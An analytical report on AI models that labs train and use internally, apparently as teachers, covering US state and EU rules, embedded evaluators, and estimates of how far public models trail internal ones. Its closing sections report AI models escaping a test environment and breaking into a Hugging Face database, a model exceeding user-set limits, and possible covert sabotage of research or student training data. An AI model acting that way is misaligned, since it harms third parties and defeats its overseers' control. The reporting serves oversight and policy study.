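The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In the example, the teacher's total is twice the threshold and the student's is a fifth of it.

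The law doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data, so the teacher's computation doesn't seem to count towards the student's total. There may be an exception if the developer makes the student by removing parameters from the teacher and training what is left. That looks like a material modification of the teacher, in which case the teacher's $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations would count towards the student's total and make the student a frontier model too.

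A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. The developer can therefore use the teacher internally, or lend it to outside testers, without publishing a report. The student in this example is too small to require a report, so customers don't get one for either model.

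A report would tell readers little about teacher models. It has to cover the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to give the model's size or say which other models helped to train it.

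A separate duty does cover the teacher. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model escapes its developer's control. Developers must send the summaries every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

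The law doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain. A developer could presumably cover all its internal models in a few paragraphs and never mention that it uses one of them to train its products. The office must let only staff who need the information see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report, but only on safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

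Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. If a company sold only small models and still published such a framework because the law required it, readers could infer that it had trained, or started training, a larger one. Readers can't draw this inference about a company that openly sells a model above the threshold, since it must publish a framework anyway.

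Employees could also reveal information about unsold models. The law protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general. Keeping a teacher model unsold is not by itself such a danger or breach.

### New York's dropped distillation clause

New York nearly adopted a rule aimed at student models. Under an early State Senate version of the bill, any model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 kept the clause but limited it to student models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

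The amendment removed the clause from the final version of New York's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as California's law does. A later guide, IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, gives the same definition.

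Suppose a chip that performs $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. Training the student in the example then costs about $22 million and training the teacher about $220 million. The 2025 version required a teacher to have cost more than $100 million, so both models would have been frontier models, but the student isn't one under the final law.

The old clause could also have revealed a teacher indirectly. If a developer had declared a model trained with only $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to be a frontier model, the only possible reason would have been that the model was distilled from a larger one. Outsiders still wouldn't have known whether the larger model was on sale.

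What remains is close to California's law. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months. They can ask for a different schedule, but unlike in California, the office has to agree to it. The office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

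New York also has a registration rule that covers unsold models. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models, and the office will publish only a list of the companies that have filed. The office can make rules, and the law lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to ask for a list of internal models without a new statute.

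However, the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A student model sold online would reach the state anyway, but a teacher model that a lab trains and runs entirely in California and Texas may fall outside the law.

### When internal use counts as a sale in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the Act, a general-purpose model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The student took twice that many operations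 to train, and the teacher took twenty times as many.

The student is the simpler case because it is on sale. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, publish a summary of its training content, and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request.

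It is harder to tell whether a teacher model has been placed on the market. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Internal use also counts if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

The first condition would fit well if the teacher checked every answer from the student before a customer saw it. It fits less well if the teacher wrote training text for three months and was then switched off, because the student can serve customers without it. The Commission could still argue that the product wouldn't exist in its present form without the teacher. In its defense, the developer could cite the Act's exclusion for models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", although that wording seems to describe models headed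 for release. The Commission's examples don't include training another model, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

A developer's plans also matter. When these rules began to apply, on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notifications from companies that were training, or planning to train, such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Meta's Behemoth took an estimated $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to pretrain, well above the threshold. If Meta still intended on 2 August to release Behemoth in the EU, it should have notified the Commission by 16 August, even though it never released the model. A lab that always meant to keep its teacher internal has a much better argument for not notifying anyone.

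### How the Commission counts a student's computation

Epoch AI had asked whether a model's training computation should include the computation used to train a larger model that generated its training data. The Commission excludes the computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation or a reward model. But developers must count the operations used to generate synthetic data, including data they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a teacher model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count.

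In the example, suppose the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and writes 4 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 1 trillion. The writing takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations:

| What the developer counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | $2.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Its training and the teacher's writing, as the guidelines require | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Its training, the writing and the teacher's own training | $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ |

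Counting the compute used to generate the synthetic data makes no legal difference here, because the student was already over the threshold. It could matter for a smaller student, such as one that took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. That model would be under the threshold by itself, but adding the compute for the same synthetic data would raise its total to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ and put it over.

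The guidelines' general rule is to count all computation that contributed to a model's abilities. This probably includes running a teacher over the student's training text to produce soft targets, although the guidelines don't mention soft targets specifically.

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models does not require developers to include the computation for the original model in a distilled model's total, although *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, states that they must. The annex does require developers to count the original's training when they reuse its parameters, so the total for a student made by pruning its teacher would include the teacher's total, as it might in California.

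A notification has to give the student model's total compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The guidelines don't ask how much of that compute went into generating synthetic data, or how many tokens it produced. An official who saw that generating 4 trillion tokens took $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations could work out from the operations per token that the teacher model had about 1 trillion active parameters.

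The student's technical documentation is a more promising source of information about an unsold teacher, because it must describe the training process. The AI Office can ask for it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

The public gets only the summary of training content. Developers have had to publish one since 2 August 2025, but have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the requirement began, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Text that a teacher wrote for a smaller model is part of that model's training content, so the summary is the public document most likely to mention a teacher. But if a developer states only that other models generated some of the data, the summary adds nothing to what Anthropic's system cards already disclose.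 The summary might also leave out a teacher that graded answers instead of writing text.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that Mayer Brown (2026) describes as an attempt to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other rules. The law firm also mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026. The date is probably a misprint, since the Commission's text is dated exactly a year earlier. If the date is right, the guidelines may have been revised and could count computation differently.

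### Which model triggers which duty

| Law | Teacher: $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, never sold | Student: $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, sold | Who could learn of the teacher, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published risk framework and confidential summaries of internal-use risk | No frontier-model duties | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's schedule |
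| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a company disclosure statement, if the model has a link to the state | No frontier-model duties | Office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| EU AI Act | Notification if the developer plans to sell it, and full duties if its internal use counts as placing it on the market | Notification, risk assessment, technical documentation and a public training summary | The Commission, within two weeks if notification is due, or the AI Office when it requests the student's documentation |

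### Embedded evaluators

Developers have also voluntarily promised to work with outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and examine its safety practices. Later that month both signed a White House document with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the document commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

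An evaluator embedded in a lab can discover a teacher model that the lab does not sell more easily than most officials can. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anyone who can watch a smaller model being trained has a good chance of learning which model wrote or graded its training data.

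Anthropic has gone furthest. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes model architecture. METR might therefore learn that a teacher exists and what Anthropic uses it for, but not how large it is.

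Evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted information. Newer evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. A lab could easily argue that the existence of an unannounced teacher is a trade secret, especially if the teacher poses no particular danger.

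CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, which OpenAI disputed.

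Evaluators had access to internal models before the pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview during that window, so METR may have seen the model weeks before the public heard of it.

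METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions, not trying to find teacher models. A lab's most capable model may not be the one that trains its products and, as GPT-4.5 shows, it may not be the largest either.

No legal filing or outside evaluation appears to have publicly revealed an unsold teacher. The public learned about Behemoth because Meta advertised it. The filings most likely to mention such a model are confidential, so the lack of disclosures is only weak evidence that these teachers don't exist.

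## How far public models understate what labs have

Labs' private models are better than their public ones for two reasons. A lab uses a new model for a while before selling it, and keeps making progress during that time. If the lab then sells only a student of that model, customers also miss whatever the student didn't learn.

### The gap as a sum

Both parts need a common unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it intends a 10-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the scale. In these units, the lab's lead over the public when a new model goes on sale is

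$$G = r\,\ell + g$$

where $r$ is the lab's yearly progress, $\ell$ is the release lag in years and $g$ is the difference between the teacher and the student. Suppose a lab starts using a teacher that scores 160, and half a year later sells a student that scores 157. If the lab improves by 14 points a year, it has a model at 167 by then. The public is 10 points behind, 7 because of the lag and 3 because it got the student. If the lab sells the teacher itself, $g$ is zero.

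For $r$, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch analysis, which found that progress had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, put the rate at about 15 points a year.

### Progress during the release lag

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June. At 14 to 15 points a year, that 63-day gap equals 2.4 to 2.6 points. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, 105 days before the sale, which equals 4.0 to 4.3 points at the same rates. The second figure is the better estimate of Anthropic's lead, because staff could use the model for their own work from February.

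These figures are averages, but labs improve in steps, so the gap on a given day can be well above the average or zero. If a lab gains 5 points every four months and releases each new model after 63 days, its best public model is 5 points behind its best internal one for those 63 days and level with it for the other two months. The average gap is about 2.6 points.

Mythos Preview was probably a larger step than usual. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, uses Anthropic's scores to predict each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The post predicts 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, slightly more than double the 18.8 hours it predicts for Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model whose system card came out later. When Epoch launched its index, the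 ECI, a doubling corresponded to about 5 points, so the difference between the two models would be about 5.5 points. Nobody measured these horizons, though, and the number of points per doubling may have changed since.

The gap also depends on which public model is used for comparison. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. Naam concluded that Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's trend but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, because earlier Claude models had scored below OpenAI's. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. If Naam was right, the gap in April was much smaller for someone who could buy models from every company than for someone who used only Claude.

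A long lag doesn't guarantee a large lead either. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI finished a first round of training on GPT-4.5 in September 2024, five to six months before it started selling the model. The formula gives about 6 or 7 points for that delay. Yet when GPT-4.5 went on sale, the much cheaper o3-mini was far better at contest mathematics. The first term estimates a lab's lead only if the model the lab is holding back is its best.

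### The difference between large and small models

No public index gives scores for both an unsold teacher and its student, so the second term has to be estimated from larger and smaller models that were both on sale. The last column of this table subtracts the progress expected between the two release dates at 14 points a year.

| Larger model | Smaller model | ECI scores | Difference | Days between releases | Difference after adjustment |
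|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 152 and 148 | 4 | 56 | about 2 |
| o1 | o1-mini | 142.7 and 136.6 | 6 | 96 | about 2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 150 and 142 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 150 and 138.8 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The Claude, mini and nano scores come from Epoch AI, with the Claude scores taken from its *Claude Opus 4.5*. GPT-5 mini was scored at medium effort, so some of the 8-point difference may reflect shorter reasoning rather than a smaller model. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which is wider than the adjusted difference in the first two rows.

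These pairs are an uncertain guide to teachers that labs never sold, partly because nobody outside the companies knows whether the larger model in any pair taught the smaller one. GPT-5 mini and nano were also budget products. A lab that meant to sell only a student would probably make it larger and spend more on it, so the gaps of 8 and 11 points are probably wider than the gap between a hidden teacher and its student.

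A lab's reasons for withholding a model also affect the gap. Meta reportedly withheld Behemoth because it wasn't enough of an improvement, and the gap should be smaller for models like that than for ones that reached the market. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at attacking software, which implies a larger gap in at least that skill. The gap can even be negative, as when Opus 5.5 outscored the more expensive Fable 5.1 on several tests.

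The next table adds the two terms, using 14 points a year and differences of 2 and 8 points.

| What the lab sells | Lag of 63 days | Lag of 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| The large model itself | 2.4 points (2 months) | 4.0 points (3.5 months) |
| Only a student, 2 points weaker | 4.4 points (4 months) | 6.0 points (5 months) |
| Only a student, 8 points weaker | 10.4 points (9 months) | 12.0 points (10 months) |

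The first row fits Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The other rows are hypothetical for 2026, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold flagship models. People who follow the labs often estimate that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones, which is 7 points at this rate. For the gap to be that large with a lag of 105 days, the public would have to get only a student about 3 points weaker than its teacher.

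### What a single score can miss

A student can match its teacher on the tests that make up most of an index and still be much worse at something the index barely covers. The shape of the curve that relates ability to test scores can also make a large gap look small. Epoch fits a logistic curve to each benchmark. In simplified form, a model with an ECI of $C$ should score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

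where $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ECI at which a model gets half the questions right, and $k$ is how steeply scores rise. Take a teacher at 158 and a student at 150, with $k = 0.2$. On an easy benchmark, with a difficulty of 140, they score 97 and 88 percent. On a harder one, with a difficulty of 155, they score 65 and 27 percent. The same 8 points look like 9 percentage points on one test and 38 on the other.

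Epoch AI writes that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the cybersecurity benchmarks people first used to compare them. Mythos Preview was much better at turning a software flaw into a working attack, but the early scores barely showed it. The difference became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

Anthropic had the same difficulty measuring its own model, Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks in its private version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, were too easy for the model, so the model's score had a wide margin of error. The AECI includes internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with Epoch's index.

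The other likely hidden gap is in rare knowledge. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 show how uneven a gap between models can be. The last column gives Opus's odds of success divided by Sonnet's, where odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer. Using odds accounts for percentages bunching together near the top of the scale.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
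| SimpleQA Verified, rare facts | 46% | 31% | 1.9 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, contest mathematics | 86% | 78% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 77% | 71% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 86% | 82% | 1.3 |

The gap is widest for rare facts, as the distillation experiments would suggest. But it is nearly as wide for contest mathematics, where student models tend to do well. Opus also came out two months later, so newer training may explain part of its lead.

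Long tasks are hard to test even when outsiders have the model. According to the abstatisticalconsulting post, the longest task in METR's current suite takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. If a teacher could manage a 40-hour project and its student only a 20-hour one, METR could hardly use the suite to tell them apart by the length of project each can manage. It might still find a difference in the length of task each completes 80 percent of the time, which the post puts at 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview and 2.6 for Opus 4.7.

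Safeguards add a third kind of understatement, which the formula leaves out. Fable 5 passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it, this happened in about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. If Opus 4.8 scores 20 percentage points lower on those questions, Fable 5's overall score is 1.6 points lower than if it had answered everything itself. So public tests can understate a lab's best model even when the lab sells it, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

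### The case for a large gap

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that the labs' best models might no longer be public in the usual way. He expected this to result from a shortage of computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety concerns, according to iPress' *Модель, яка "лякає"* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also raised the possibility that companies would routinely keep their best models for internal use. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies could come to use their most capable systems internally, with little outside oversight.

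Nine weeks after Ball's remark, anyone could buy Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class. That counts against the stronger version of his claim, that the best models stay private permanently. It fits a weaker version, since customers got the model without some of its most dangerous capabilities.

Later disclosures from Anthropic support Ball better. In its August 2026 risk report, the company described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. They found Model 2 noticeably better at many internal tasks, though it was a smaller advance than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

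A teacher generates data when it writes training text, so Model 2 is one of the best candidates for an unsold teacher since Behemoth. But "data generation" could cover material for tests and experiments as well as training data for products. Model 2 also isn't known to be larger than Mythos 5.

By November there were more such models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, says METR's report of 5 November lists three models: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4, in September or October. In the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says METR had scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen.

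Anthropic staff with access to the newest and most capable model also said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Staff may also have become better at using the models in the meantime.

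Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report. If it was the first public model to match Model 2, the public waited 101 to 131 days for that level of ability, depending on when in July Model 2's training ended. At Epoch's rate, that wait corresponds to a gap of 4 to 5 points, similar to the estimate for Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Anthropic has published scores that would test whether Fable 5.2 was the first public model to match Model 2.

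Later in November, Axios reported a stronger claim, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The investigation drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. So many sources make a real difference likely, but "far more capable" is not quantified. The published examples are mathematical proofs, where a specialised model with a lot of computing can produce striking results without being much better at ordinary work.

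### The case for a small gap

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took this to mean that no big improvement was close. But within three months OpenAI released o1-mini, which scores 6.6 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched in June. At a rate of 14 points a year, three months of progress would add 3.5 points. Murati may have described OpenAI's finished models accurately while a better one was still in development, but her statement was a poor guide to what the company would have by the autumn.

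Competition gives labs a more lasting reason to release good models promptly, since a company that delays its best model risks losing customers to a rival. This seems to have kept delays short for models that the labs meant to sell, as both companies were selling newer flagships within about two months of holding one back. But it did not bring Model 2 to market. An exploratory model may be badly behaved, slow or too expensive to serve, and competition doesn't fix those problems.

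In August 2026, despite competition, OpenAI paused some model work and slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first. Anthropic later told Axios that it might hold back models even when doing so was costly. At Epoch's rate, another three months of delay would add 3.5 points to the gap between public models and what labs have.

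Another argument for a small gap is that lab employees use tools that anyone can buy, which they would seem to have little reason to do if they had something half a year better. For example, OpenAI said that many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default, though they presumably also have Astra. But a fast, cheap model is often the sensible choice for routine work, so this doesn't show that the larger Astra is only slightly better. Anthropic's heavy internal use of Mythos 5 and Model 2 suggests a larger gap.

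However, public models do overtake older internal ones. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The public model was almost nine times as fast, although better software for coordinating agents or more computing power could explain some of the difference. A private model from six or twelve months ago may therefore no longer be much more useful than the models on sale.

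The evidence suggests that in 2026 Anthropic's public models trail its internal ones by a few months, mostly because of the release lag. The METR report covers only Anthropic. For OpenAI and Google, outsiders know the dates of a few delayed models but have no comparable series of internal scores.

### Forecasting from public scores

If labs' internal models stay a steady distance ahead of public ones, forecasts of lab capabilities based on public models will be late by a fixed amount. The best public model in Epoch's list scores 173. A forecaster who adds 14 points a year would expect a public model to reach 187 in a year. A lab 4 points ahead has only 10 points left to gain, so it would reach 187 in about 8.6 months. A lab 12 points ahead would reach it in less than two months. The correction matters most for events that can happen inside a lab, such as the automation of AI research, and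 very little for questions about jobs or schools, which depend on what people can buy.

Such small leads are hard to see in the data. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the estimated effect of Mythos Preview's release lag.

Acceleration is a harder problem for forecasters. If the lag and the teacher-student gap stay the same, the public score $P$ follows the lab's internal score $I$ with a delay:

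$$P(t) = I(t-\ell) - g$$

Any change in the lab's rate of progress then shows up in public scores after the delay $\ell$. With a lag of 105 days, an outsider would see a speed-up about three and a half months late. If the lag is growing, the speed-up will also look smaller in public scores than it is.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but cautioned that the figure was uncertain. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

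The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models make it much harder to claim, as someone could from public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. But according to the same post, adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which is small compared with METR's margin of error. The internal scores were more useful for showing that the faster progress had continued than for measuring how fast it was.

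If Anthropic's rate were 1.9 times Epoch's 14 points a year, a 105-day lag would equal 7.7 points instead of 4.0. This is only an illustration, because the two indexes have different scales, but it shows why the public can fall further behind even if the release schedule doesn't change.

### Relying on safety tests of the student

Tests of a public model are the right evidence about the risks to its users, but much weaker evidence about a more capable model the lab runs internally. A teacher may be able to break into a company's network even if its student can't. If the student can, the teacher probably can too, although a student may be better at a skill it practised heavily.

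An unreleased model's behaviour is even harder to infer from public models than its skill. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is on sale, kept to safety restrictions much better than its predecessor, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded limits that users had set. According to Axios, Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions.

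An internal model can harm people who never use it. In July OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that the public had no access to the models involved. Tests of the public GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered a version with different safeguards.

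Transformer also describes the risk that an internal model could quietly sabotage research, for example by altering results or steering staff towards dead ends. A teacher could also put flaws into its students' training data. Tests of the students might catch those flaws, but they wouldn't reveal other damage the teacher had done inside the lab.

A safety test at public launch also comes after months of internal use. Anthropic held its first 24-hour internal alignment review before giving its staff wide access to the early Mythos Preview in February. General customers got a model of that class 105 days later.
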